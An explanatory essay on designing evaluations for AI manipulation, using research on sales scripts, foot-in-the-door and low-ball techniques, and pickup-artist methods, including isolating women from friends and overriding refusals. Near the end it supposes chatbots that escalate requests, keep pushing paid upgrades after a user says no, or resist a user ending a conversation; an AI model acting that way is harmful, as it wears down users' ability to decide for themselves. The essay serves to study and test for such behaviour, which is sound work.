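# What Sales Scripts, Seduction Coaching and Cult Recruitment Reveal About Measuring AI Manipulation

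## Manipulation, persuasion and the three tactics under test

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about a choice. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it in advertising, medicine, politics and family life. AI developers and academic researchers now test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, manipulate their users. Many of these tests cover a single message or conversation, but organised persuaders often work over a longer period. Sales forces follow scripts that begin with small agreements, and seduction coaches teach a staged approach. High-control groups (groups that regulate much of their members' time, relationships and information, often called cults) run recruitment programmes, and criminal compounds run online scams from playbooks. Escalation, isolation and commitment are three tactics that recur in these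 methods and are easy to miss in a short test.

### Four kinds of influence

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication, so the word covers both honest argument and manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses this broad sense. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It treats deception, which means instilling a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. It excludes coercion from persuasion because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, whereas coercion relies on "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence.

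A man who wants to borrow £500 from his sister could persuade her rationally by showing her his payslip and proposing a repayment date. He could manipulate her by bringing up every favour he has done her until she feels too guilty to refuse. Telling her the money is for rent when it is for a gambling debt would be deception, and threatening to smash her car windows would be coercion. Real conversations often mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and also shames the client's body.

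Philosophers have not agreed on what all manipulation has in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle wrote and revised in March 2026, sorts most theories into three rough groups. Some theorists hold that manipulation bypasses reason, often because the influence is hidden. That fits subliminal advertising but fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, since the target usually knows what is going on. Others see manipulation as trickery that leads the target to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason. A third group sees it as pressure short of coercion, which explains nagging and emotional blackmail well but quiet misdirection poorly. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, and a few doubt that any definition will cover every case.

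The choice of definition affects what an AI test counts as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user. Under that definition, a chatbot that openly begs a user every day not to cancel a subscription is not manipulating them, because its aim is not hidden. A definition based on weakened reasoning would include the begging if it wears down the user's ability to think the decision through.

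Definitions also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps those that raise sales. The software has no human-like intentions, but it could end up with methods that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on decision-making, so a tester can apply their definition without deciding what, if anything, a model intends.

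### Harm and its measures

El-Sayed and colleagues divide the harm that manipulation can do into process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy in deciding, whatever they then decide. Outcome harm is damage that follows from the new belief or action. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, sound dietary advice may lead someone to eat better and then, unintentionally, to develop an eating disorder. A guilt trip that gets a smoker to quit improves the smoker's health but, on this view, still causes process harm by wronging the smoker.

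Propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, stands in for process harm. Efficacy, which is how much an interaction changes what people believe or do compared with a control condition, stands in for outcome harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this pairing in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. They call efficacy "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments as well as manipulative ones.

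High efficacy alone is not evidence of manipulation, and low propensity is reassuring only about the tactics the testers looked for. Researchers also may not inflict lasting harm in order to study it, so *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* relies on belief shift, a short-term change that they can record during or soon after a conversation. This restriction is severe for the study of isolation, because no responsible experimenter would set out to cut a participant off from friends.

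### Escalation, isolation and commitment

Escalation means making requests larger, or a relationship more intimate, step by step. Isolation means reducing a person's contact with people who might advise otherwise, or reducing the person's trust in them. Commitment means getting a person to agree to something or invest in it early, which makes it harder to refuse later.

The tactics often occur together. Suppose the brother borrows £20 in March and £100 in May before he asks for £500 in July. The rising sums are escalation. If his sister now feels that she can't refuse without going back on her earlier generosity, the first loans have also worked as commitments. If he also persuades her that their parents can't be trusted on money, he has begun to isolate her from the people most likely to object. The tactics can also occur separately. A non-refundable deposit, for example, uses commitment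 without escalation.

All three tactics have innocent uses. A physiotherapist raises the load week by week, a savings club asks its members for a pledge, and a friend may urge someone to stay away from a violent partner. The tactics become manipulative when they weaken the person's ability to reason about the choice.

The three tactics are hard to detect because each is a property of a sequence or a relationship. The July request, read alone, is an ordinary question between siblings. One remark that a friend sounds unsupportive may be fair, but similar remarks about every friend over several months can leave a person with nobody else to ask.

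The law of England and Wales already deals with this difficulty in cases of domestic abuse. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence if it is repeated or continuous. The definition in West Northamptonshire Council's *Coercive or controlling behaviour* covers acts designed to make a person subordinate or dependent, and lists isolation from sources of support first. The Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, notes that the conduct "might seem innocent" when an incident is considered on its own, and asks prosecutors to assess the cumulative pattern. They may use an incident that they earlier declined to charge. Evidence of isolation can come from outside the couple's conversations, such as lost contact with relatives or withdrawal from a club. The offence applies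 only to partners, former partners and family members, so it does not cover a salesperson or a chatbot, but the evidential problem is much the same.

Long conversations with AI systems create room for such patterns. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a system that remembers much of what a user has said can persuade in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". Some test designers have started to include conversation history. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), a benchmark of relational manipulation, supplements 110 single prompts with 40 staged scenarios, which involve things like sustained pressure and repeated contact and each contain a short trace of earlier conversation. Without an added safeguard, the model complied harmfully in 30 per cent of the 20 scenarios on the attacker's side and in none of the 20 on the victim's side. A supplied history lets a tester see how a model continues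 a sequence, but not whether it would start one.

### The coverage test

An evaluation may find no manipulation because the model used none, or because the test had no way of detecting it. Four questions, which together make up the coverage test, help to tell these cases apart for any one tactic:

1. Could the tactic occur in the test?
2. Would the people or models that score the transcripts label it?
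3. Would the test measure its effect?
4. Is there a comparison that isolates it?

A hypothetical chatbot asks its user for a small favour on Monday, an app store rating. On Friday, it asks the same user to pay £120 for a year's subscription.

A test that consists of one conversation ends after the first request, so it cannot include the escalation to the second. The chatbot has to talk to the same user again, with some record of the earlier conversation. One long conversation containing both requests would be a partial substitute, but it would leave out the days between them.

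Labelling is the next obstacle. Evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that labels or scores transcripts. A judge that reads one message at a time, with instructions to look for guilt, fear or false urgency, will find only two polite requests. To label the escalation, it must read the Monday and Friday requests together and have a category for requests that grow.

As for the effect, a questionnaire about the user's opinions would miss it. The outcome that matters is whether the user pays on Friday.

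Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users do pay. To find out how much Monday's favour contributed, researchers would need to randomly assign users either to both requests or to the same week of conversation with only the Friday request. If 200 of 1,000 users in the comparison group pay, the favour added about ten percentage points. If the comparison group never talked to the chatbot, the difference would also include the effect of five days of friendly talk. The researchers would also have to count everyone they assigned, including users who refused on Monday, because dropping them would leave an unusually willing group and inflate the result.

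An evaluation that passes on the first two questions can measure propensity for the tactic, but it must pass on all four to measure the tactic's efficacy. Even a clean ten-point difference would not show how the favour worked. Rating the app may have made users feel awkward about refusing, or it may have made them notice that they liked the product, and only the first looks like manipulation.

### Evidence from organised persuaders

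Testers need to decide which tactics to look for, and people who persuade for a living are an obvious source. Rhoads and Cialdini explain why in *The Business of Influence*. Salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters depend on getting others to agree for their income. They teach trainees the procedures that work, and they either drop the ones that fail or go out of business, so the strongest procedures should accumulate over time. An organisation whose staff make the same approach hundreds of times a week can also compare results in a way that a lone persuader cannot.

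Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, built much of his research on this idea. Mortensen and Cialdini recount in *Full-Cycle Social Psychology for Theory and Application* (2010) that one of them trained undercover to sell cars, photography and vacuum cleaners, and came away with dozens of techniques to study. Most were powerful "according to the trainers", but sales trainers and seduction coaches earn money by claiming that their methods work. Commercial survival is also weak evidence that a method works, because a firm with a good product can prosper while teaching its trainees a useless script.

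Failed attempts at persuasion are rarely recorded. Customers who turn a salesperson away don't write testimonials, and few recruiters keep notes on unsuccessful conversations. The people who do appear in the record have also selected themselves, or the persuader has selected them. If a group invites 1,000 strangers to dinner, 50 come, and 10 of those later join, the organisers can truthfully say that one guest in five becomes a member. But the dinner may not have changed anyone's mind, because the people most open to joining were the most likely to accept the invitation.

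In studies, professionals have not reliably predicted which messages persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 campaign messages in a survey experiment with 23,167 participants. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), neither experience nor issue expertise helped the practitioners. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted how well seven messages would promote masks more accurately than laypeople did, but every group overestimated the effects.

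These findings apply only in part to salespeople and recruiters. They concern short, one-way messages, and a campaign consultant seldom learns which sentence persuaded a voter. A door-to-door seller finds out within minutes whether the customer will buy, and can adjust. Even with good records, though, persuasion is hard to predict. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a complete archive of 146 advertising experiments by 51 American campaigns, including the failures. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted the results only to a limited extent, and how well they did so varied with the context. Sales manuals and recruiters' memoirs are much weaker records, because their writers choose what to include.

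A documented practice therefore shows what a test should look for, but not that the practice works. Mortensen and Cialdini treat field observation as a first step, followed by controlled experiments and then a return to the field to check whether the results match. Such experiments exist for some practices, including the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

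## How sales scripts build from small agreements to large ones

The sociologist Robin Leidner took the training for life insurance agents at Combined Insurance, a large company in the American Midwest. She described it in *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), a study of two firms that standardised how their staff dealt with the public. Trainers taught her a sales script that covered exactly what to say, how to stand and when to make eye contact. She also chanted "I feel happy! I feel terrific!" to build up a positive attitude.

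Leidner also studied McDonald's, which scripts its counter staff too. But someone who walks into a restaurant has usually decided to buy something, whereas an insurance agent often has to persuade the customer to buy. Combined therefore went further, and Leidner describes how it trained agents in a set of manoeuvres for overcoming customers' resistance. An appendix covers how the company revised its script.

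A script lets the agent prepare for refusals, an advantage that has little to do with eloquence. The customer hears the presentation once and has to improvise a refusal, while the agent has heard the same refusal many times and rehearsed a reply. An objection that would end an ordinary conversation therefore leads to the next part of the sale.

### From the first question to the contract

An insurance sale can begin with a question about the customer's existing cover. Niemi and Heinonen (2024), in *'Have you insured yourself in any way?'*, studied how salespeople use such a question to promote life insurance as an additional service. The question collects information and also leads both sides to expect a negotiation. A customer who answers that she has no life cover has described the gap that the salesperson is about to offer to fill. She hasn't agreed to buy anything, but she would find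 it awkward to claim a minute later that she needs nothing.

Cialdini describes a car sale in his book *Influence*. The salesperson first offers a price several hundred dollars below what competitors charge. The dealership never intends to honour this price and offers it only to get the customer to decide to buy. Once she has decided, she fills in purchase forms and works out the financing. The salesperson may encourage her to take the car home for a day and show it to her neighbours. She now has a stake in the purchase, and she has probably thought of several new reasons for wanting this car.

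Then the salesperson finds a mistake in the price, or a manager refuses to approve the deal because the dealership would lose money. The price rises to roughly what other dealers charge. The customer can still walk away, but she would have to give up a car she has already shown to the neighbours and start again elsewhere. If the manager takes the blame for the increase, the customer can't easily be angry with the salesperson. Psychologists call this low-balling.

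The low-ball relies on consistency. According to Cialdini, professionals appear to base most of their attempts at influence on six principles: consistency, reciprocity, social validation, liking, authority and scarcity. Scarcity often supplies the time limit in a sale, because an offer that ends today gives the customer a reason not to go home and think about it.

The customers who get as far as the forms may simply have wanted the car most, so only an experiment can show whether the early steps cause the later agreement.

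### Foot-in-the-door: the original studies and what followed

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique in 1966. In one, a caller phoned women in California and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could come into the house for two hours and list every household product in it. About 53 per cent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who received only the large request.

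The experiment had two other groups. In one, the caller had telephoned earlier just to introduce the organisation, and about 28 per cent of the women agreed to the visit. In the other, the women had said they would answer the questions but never had to, and about 33 per cent agreed to the visit. Getting acquainted therefore explained little of the difference, and promising to answer questions explained only part of it. Most of the increase appeared among women who had done the small favour.

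The differences were larger in Freedman and Fraser's second experiment. Their assistants asked householders to display a small sign about safe driving, and about two weeks later a different person asked them to put up a large, ugly one on the front lawn. About 76 per cent agreed to the large sign, compared with 17 per cent of people who heard only the second request. When the first request was about another cause, or was to sign a petition, nearly half still agreed to the large sign.

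*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication in two countries, reports that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 the difference was not statistically significant in either country, and people had also become less willing to comply. That drop makes the 2013 result harder to interpret, because if hardly anyone will let strangers search the house, asking for a small favour first is unlikely to show an effect, even if it would still influence a more reasonable request.

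Reviews that combine many experiments find that making a small request first has a modest effect. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) report a correlation of 0.17, even under the best conditions, between receiving the earlier request and agreeing to the later one. If 30 per cent of people would accept a large request on its own, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 45 per cent.

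*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) estimates a somewhat larger effect from studies in which both requests were for help, a donation or something similar. Its standardised difference of 0.44 would raise the same 30 per cent to about 49 per cent, with a plausible range of 42 to 56.

Both reviews' findings are limited to certain kinds of request. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the technique needs a prosocial request, meaning one that helps other people. Ferguson and colleagues left out studies with morally neutral requests, such as taking part in market research. In the other studies they reviewed, doing something good did not reliably lead people to do more good. In studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards, such as cheating, a good deed made that behaviour slightly more likely, as if people felt it entitled them to misbehave.

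The evidence is strongest for charities and much weaker for companies seeking profit. Householders who have put up a road safety sign may see themselves as public-spirited, but it is less clear how accepting a free shampoo sample would change the way shoppers see themselves.

Small gestures can also take the place of larger ones. Researchers who study "slacktivism" expect that someone who has worn a ribbon or liked a post will feel they have done their part. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts this prediction with commitment theory, which predicts that people will be more likely to agree to a larger request if they felt free to refuse the first one and had no reason beyond goodwill to accept it.

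Timing and who makes the request may also matter. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the second request came from the same person or a different one, and whether it came immediately or two days later. People who had agreed to the small request were more likely than a control group to accept the large one, except when the same person asked again immediately, where the technique backfired. However, Dillard and colleagues found no relation between the delay and the size of the effect across the studies they combined. The question matters for AI testing because a chatbot that makes two requests in a single conversation reproduces the condition that backfired in the 1999 study.

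A persuader can also begin with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then retreat to a smaller one. Dillard and colleagues found that this door-in-the-face technique had an effect about as small as foot-in-the-door, and that it worked only when the second request followed quickly. Researchers in Cologne put Cialdini's original questions to 410 people on a university campus 45 years after the first study and found almost the same pattern, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*. The usual explanation is reciprocity, in which the persuader appears to make a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. A test that looked only for growing requests would miss this technique.

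### Low-balling: when the terms change after agreement

Cialdini and three colleagues tested low-balling in 1978. In their first experiment, they asked students to take part in a psychology study and waited until the students had agreed before telling them it would start at seven in the morning. They told students in the control group the time at the outset. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) reports that 18 of the 34 low-balled students (53 per cent) complied, compared with 7 of 29 (24 per cent) in the control group.

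Burger and Caputo combined this result with 18 other comparisons from published studies. They found that 53.7 per cent of low-balled people complied, against 32.6 per cent of people who heard the full terms from the beginning. They calculated these figures by pooling the participants from all the studies, which can mislead when the studies differ in size and difficulty. Comparing the two groups within each study and then averaging the differences gives a similar gap, about 22 percentage points instead of 21. A more serious worry is that the analysis includes only published work, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

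The size of the increase seems to matter. In one of the experiments, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) wanted people to give two dollars to the American Cancer Society. They asked for part of the sum first, then for the rest if the person agreed.

When the first request was for $1.50, 40.5 per cent of people gave the full two dollars. That fell to 18.9 per cent when the first request was for a dollar and to 10.8 per cent when it was for 50 cents. In the control group, which was asked for two dollars from the start, 26.3 per cent gave. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the apparent benefit of starting at $1.50 could easily be chance, but giving clearly declined as the gap between the first request and two dollars widened.

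Burger and Caputo found something similar when they pooled the five comparisons in which the final cost was at least 50 per cent higher than the first. Of the low-balled people, 27.6 per cent complied, against 35.5 per cent of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant with 312 people in total, so the result gives a reason to doubt that large increases help but does not show that they backfire. Burger and Caputo suggest that a big increase may look like a trick and provoke resistance, or that people may compare the new price with the old one and find it unreasonable.

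In foot-in-the-door studies, by contrast, the second request is often much larger than the first, for example a two-hour search of the house after a few questions about soap. In a low-ball, the salesperson changes the terms of a single agreement, so the customer can compare the new price directly with the old one. A person in a foot-in-the-door study can't make that comparison, because the second request is for something else and the first had no price.

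Both kinds of experiment usually stop after two requests. A sales presentation may contain many more, and the effects may not add up. Ten small agreements might produce a much stronger commitment than one, or the customer might notice the pattern by the fourth and become wary.

### Why an early yes might lead to a later one

Self-perception theory holds that people work out what they are like partly by watching what they do. A woman who has answered questions about soap may conclude that she is the sort of person who helps with surveys, and so agree to the next request. If the theory is right, a more demanding first favour should have a stronger effect, because it gives her stronger evidence of what she is like. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports no such relationship and judges the theory seriously flawed as an account of the technique. However, it also reports that the effect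 depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. That fits the theory better, since a person who was paid for a favour has another explanation for having done it.

A second explanation is that people feel uncomfortable when their actions are inconsistent, so they act in line with what they have already done. This discomfort resembles cognitive dissonance, the tension psychologists believe people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. One of the standard experiments on dissonance recently failed to replicate. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), who took part in the replication, agree in *When replication fails* that the failure does not disprove the theory. But it does make dissonance a weaker basis for explaining sales techniques.

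The customer may also feel obliged to the person who asked. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty tested this in 1981 by having someone new announce the worse terms in a low-ball. The effect shrank or disappeared, as expected if people feel they owe the first requester something. But obligation cannot explain Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, in which a stranger made the large request and most people still agreed. The low-ball may depend more on the relationship with the requester than foot-in-the-door does.

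People may stick to an agreement simply because they worry about how backing out would look. In two experiments by Burger and Cornelius (2003), participants who were interrupted before they could answer the first request aloud were less likely to accept the worse terms than those who had said yes. Nobody had heard the interrupted participants agree, so perhaps they could refuse without seeming mean or insincere. The result also fits the other explanations, since a promise spoken aloud may create a stronger commitment. Burger and Caputo think commitment to the action, commitment to the person and concern about appearances probably all contribute. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes involved in foot-in-the-door, including resistance to pressure, consistency and self-perception.

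Getting someone to agree out of embarrassment looks more like manipulation than getting her to agree because she has discovered that she cares about road safety. An experimenter can begin to tell the two apart by having someone else make the final request, or by letting people refuse in private.

### Three days to change one's mind

American law gives some customers a chance to reconsider after the salesperson has gone. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, adopted its cooling-off rule in 1972 after hearing complaints about door-to-door sellers who used deception to get inside, applied heavy pressure and misrepresented what they sold. The rule covers most sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home, and of $130 or more at temporary premises such as a hotel room or fairground. The buyer may cancel without giving a reason until midnight on the third business day. At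 the time of the sale, the seller must explain this right and provide a cancellation form. If the buyer cancels, the seller must refund the money within ten business days.

The buyer can cancel without proving that the salesperson did anything wrong, which avoids the difficulty prosecutors face in proving a pattern of coercive control. The rule is based on the assumption that an agreement made at home, with the seller sitting opposite, is less reliable than one the buyer still stands by three days later. The delay also gives the buyer time to talk to family or neighbours before the deal becomes final.

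The rule has large gaps. It exempts insurance, so it would not have covered Combined's policies, although state laws often give policyholders a separate period to cancel. It also does not cover car sales negotiated at the dealer's permanent showroom, so the low-balled car would not have qualified. Sales made entirely online or by telephone are excluded too, and that would include a subscription sold by a chatbot.

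Salespeople have also tried to make agreements last through the three-day cancellation period. In *Influence*, Cialdini describes companies that had customers, rather than the salesperson, fill in the sales agreement. The companies believed that customers who wrote out the order themselves were less likely to cancel it. This claim comes from sales training, not a controlled comparison, but the rule does have a real weakness here, because any commitment the customer made during the visit remains after the salesperson has left.

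### What a test needs in order to detect the sequence

A test can detect this tactic in an AI system only if the system can make several requests of its own, including the first. The people labeling the transcripts also need to know how much money or time the user would spend on each request. Otherwise, a modest increase after an agreement will look like an ordinary price correction.

To measure the effect, researchers need a comparison group that receives only the last request, on the same terms and after the same amount of conversation with the system. Freedman and Fraser's introductory phone call was an early version of this control. Researchers could also let people cancel, as the cooling-off rule does, and count how many still stand by the choice three days later. A low cancellation rate would be hard to interpret on its own, since people might not cancel because they feel committed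 or because they are satisfied.

Researchers should choose the spacing of the requests as carefully as their size. If the result from Chartrand and colleagues holds for chatbots, a system that makes two requests within ten minutes could appear harmless, or even unpersuasive, when the same requests made two days apart would work. With a single-session test, researchers can't tell whether a tactic fails or needs more time between requests.

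Finally, the groups have to be large enough to detect the modest effects that later research found. Freedman and Fraser's first experiment had 36 women in each group. With groups that size, researchers would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 per cent, the effect that Dillard and colleagues' estimate implies. For an 80 per cent chance, they would need about 160 people in each group.

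## Seduction coaching, staged escalation and separation from friends

Seduction coaches sell heterosexual men a staged method for getting women to date or have sex with them. Like a sales script, the method begins with small requests and prepares the man for refusals. The men who study it call themselves the seduction community, and outsiders usually call them pickup artists.

*Picking Up and Acting Out* (Clift, 2007), an honours thesis at the University of Texas, traces the history of the seduction community. Members regard Eric Weber's book *How to Pick Up Girls* (1970) as a forerunner. In the late 1980s Ross Jeffries built a method on neurolinguistic programming, a school of hypnosis based on the idea that ordinary-seeming conversation can reach the subconscious. One of his students started an internet newsgroup in 1994. A coach known as Mystery then moved the teaching from seminar rooms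 to public places, and the journalist Neil Strauss made the community famous with his bestseller *The Game* (2005). By late 2006 one website listed more than 150 local groups in over forty countries. On forums, members post "field reports" describing their encounters with women. Some members use them to ask for advice, but Clift found that the reports more often serve as "documented bragging".

The sociologist Rachel O'Neill studied the London scene in 2012 and 2013, sitting in on courses and interviewing 32 trainers, managers, organisers and students. *The Work of Seduction* (O'Neill, 2015) describes a business that offers private coaching, weekend courses and live-in programmes. Some trainers film themselves approaching women, usually without the women's knowledge, and show the footage to students. A weekend course costs about £800, according to *Q&A with Rachel O'Neill, author of Seduction*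 (LSE Review of Books, 2019).

The coaches also use escalation on their own customers. *Masculinising Spaces*, an extract from O'Neill's book, describes how one company sold a week-long residential course for over £4,000. A trainer promoted it to men already on the weekend course, then called up a current client, who urged them to find the money whatever their financial situation. One student, whom O'Neill calls Anwar, left a weekend course elated and became depressed a week later. He was then considering a £6,500 residential course.

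### The stages of an approach

O'Neill told LSE Review of Books that trainers plan each encounter around a "flexible but predetermined script", with particular kinds of talk and touch for each stage. The man starts with small requests, such as asking the woman to stop and talk or go for a coffee. Her answers show him whether to ask for more, so each early request tests her compliance and leads to the next. He increases physical contact just as gradually.

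Research on the foot-in-the-door technique gives this sequence little support. The requests aren't for a good cause, and a man often makes several in one evening. That is close to the situation in which Chartrand and colleagues found that people were less likely to comply, where the same person made a second request immediately after the first.

A woman's friends might advise her to go home when they are out together. In the community's jargon, which Clift collected in a glossary, these friends are "obstacles". The man has to win them over or have a male friend keep them occupied, and he may then move the woman to another place. Scotto di Carlo (2023), in *No Does Not Always Mean No*, found traces of this in 112 field reports from two forums. When the writer was the subject of a verb and the woman its object, the three most common verbs were "take", "pull" and "walk".

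This isolation lasts an evening, whereas a controlling partner may isolate someone for years. The man doesn't have to criticize her friends. Once she is away from them, they can't notice that she is uneasy or has drunk too much. Leaving the group isn't evidence of manipulation in itself, since people who like each other also go off alone. But a man who thinks of her friends as obstacles has planned to separate her from them before finding out what she wants.

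Coaches also use the model to prepare men for a woman's refusal of sex, which they call "last minute resistance". The term implies that her objection is a token gesture for the man to overcome. O'Neill calls it the "lynchpin of all seduction practice". In the forum reports that Scotto di Carlo analysed, a little over half of the uses of the term presented refusal as a problem to solve, an obstacle or an enemy in a war. Members suggested, for instance, that the woman was testing the man or worrying about her reputation, but they rarely considered that she might not want sex. When one man described trying again after a woman had stopped him, some members congratulated him, while others warned that he had been too forceful and could face a rape conviction.

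### Where persuasion ends

Sexual contact without consent is assault, and a woman who has refused or is unconscious is not consenting, whatever she agreed to earlier in the evening. Scotto di Carlo describes persistence after a woman's verbal and physical rejection as sexual coercion or even assault, and some of the forum posts recount this behaviour. Some of the men O'Neill interviewed told her they had disregarded women's refusals because they believed they knew what women really wanted.

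Two pickup instructors and their student were prosecuted over the rape of a woman in San Diego. In October 2013 the instructors approached her and a friend as they waited for a taxi after leaving a bar at about two in the morning, and invited them to an apartment. The woman was passed out in a bed there when she was raped, according to court documents cited in 10News' *Sentencing for man who raped intoxicated woman* (2017). A court convicted the instructors of rape charges and sentenced each to eight years in prison. The student pleaded guilty and received the same sentence, the longest California law allowed, according to The Daily Beast's *Pickup Artists Rape Survivor* (2017). The victim had done much of the investigating herself.

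Courthouse News reports that the student had written about the rape in a detailed post on a pickup training website. A tally of "successes" from field reports can therefore include rape. Because the victim was unconscious and could not have been persuaded, the case provides no evidence of how well the method persuades.

### The method in text messages

A man on a dating app has only words to work with, so messaging guides are the part of seduction coaching closest to a chatbot. *Pick-up advice for online dating* (Sandell, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, analyses *The Message Game* (2020), a guide by a dating coach who writes as Ice White.

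White tells his readers that every message should serve one aim, arranging a meeting as quickly as possible. He recommends raising the subject indirectly, for example by asking about a woman's tastes before suggesting a date to match. Sandell points out that she will then find the date harder to decline, because she has already said she enjoys the activity. An insurance seller's question about existing cover works in much the same way.

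If the woman hesitates, White advises reassuring her, even with something untrue, and then pressing the suggestion until she agrees. He takes her eventual agreement as a sign that she was interested.

Sandell classifies the advice as manipulation because it is goal-directed, intentional and covert. The covertness is debatable, since people on a dating app generally expect that a match may want to meet. The pushing is stronger evidence of manipulation because it wears down the woman's reluctance without giving her a new reason to go, and it can do so even if she knows what the man wants.

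Tactics for dealing with the woman's friends are less necessary in the guide, because a private chat already excludes her friends. Most conversations with chatbots are private too, so a system could benefit from a user's separation from other people without having caused it.

### Evidence that the methods work

The National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, reports no good scientific evidence for the community's best-known techniques. *'The language of attraction' used by pick-up artists* (2018) calls the community's faith in the power of words "wishful thinking". The men themselves report most of the successes on record. White illustrates his guide with screenshots of his own conversations, but Sandell notes that he could have forged them or left out the failures.

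Even honest reports would be hard to interpret, because the training gets men to approach far more women. Suppose one woman in 20 would give her number to any friendly stranger. A man who used to approach two women a year and now approaches 200 can expect ten numbers, even if everything he learned about what to say is useless.

The forum reports are similarly weak evidence of persuasion. According to Scotto di Carlo, sex followed in every report that mentioned little or no resistance, and the writers credited their own skill. A simpler explanation is that the women wanted to have sex. The writers also claimed that sex followed in 23.2 per cent of the reports of strong resistance, but some of these may describe coercion or assault.

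Direct observation gives a more favourable picture. Whitley and Zhou (2020), in *Clueless*, interviewed 34 men in Canada and spent more than 200 hours observing the community. After the interviews, they asked to watch the men approach strangers. Almost all the women responded positively, and well over half of the conversations ended with an exchange of phone numbers or Facebook details. But the men had volunteered for the study, and there was no comparison group of untrained men. After a few tips from a veteran member, one of the researchers also approached a woman, and she asked to add him on Facebook. This is only one case, but it raises the possibility that a friendly manner accounts for much of the success.

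*Inequity in the pursuit of intimacy* (Hambling-Jones and Merrison, 2012) used secret audio recordings of pickup artists talking to women in Britain. The recordings preserve the women's replies, which a man can forget or reinterpret when he writes about the encounter later, but they can't show what would have happened without the training. Neither the paper nor O'Neill's book includes women's own accounts, so this research largely omits the people best placed to say whether they felt persuaded or pressured.

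Coaches have a financial interest in blaming failure on the student rather than the method. Many of the men O'Neill interviewed admitted that training had done little to improve their relationships with women, yet they blamed themselves. Anwar had taken a course to win one particular woman, who then left him because, she said, he had changed. He insisted that the problem was how he had used the tools. If every failure means that the student needs more practice, no result can count against the method, and the coach can sell him another course. But one man told Whitley and Zhou that he had paid almost $2,000 for a course that was "just a waste of time".

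Many participants say they gained something, though often it was ordinary social confidence. The men in Canada described years of loneliness and shyness, and more than half were immigrants, some of whom knew almost nobody when they arrived. They reported making friends, speaking better in public and getting job interviews. Benefits at work were also among the most common themes in O'Neill's London interviews. Whitley and Zhou compare some of the community's practices to cognitive behavioural therapy and peer support. If they are right, repeatedly practising talking to strangers could help a shy man even if the theory behind his lessons is false.

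The National Elf Service is more sceptical. It points out that men who volunteer for such a study may be the ones who benefited, and may tell researchers what sounds respectable. A five-a-side football team might provide the same friendships. One participant told Whitley and Zhou that the community "closes you off to everyone who's not a pickup person", and a few called it a cult.

### Recording what follows a refusal

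A man who follows White's guide starts indirectly, reassures the woman if she hesitates and pushes if reassurance fails. His first message may look the same as one from a man who would accept a refusal. An observer can tell the two men apart only by seeing what each does when the woman says no.

Two chatbots might suggest a paid upgrade in identical words. When the user declines, one drops the subject, while the other tells her she deserves the upgrade and asks twice more. A test in which every user agrees at once would give both chatbots the same score, so the test needs some users who hesitate and some who refuse, real or simulated. It should also include users who try to say goodbye, because some AI companions push intimacy or resist ending the conversation.

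Hesitation and refusal call for different labels. Explaining the refund terms to a user who is unsure about the price is rational persuasion. Reassurance without information is more suspect, and so is repeating a request after a clear no. A model judge has to read the user's reply together with the system's next few messages to tell these cases apart.

The measured rate of pushing also depends on which conversations testers count. If users refuse something in 50 of 1,000 conversations and the system keeps pushing in 40 of those, its rate is 4 per cent across all conversations but 80 per cent after a refusal. The lower figure would make a persistent system look restrained because most users never refused anything.

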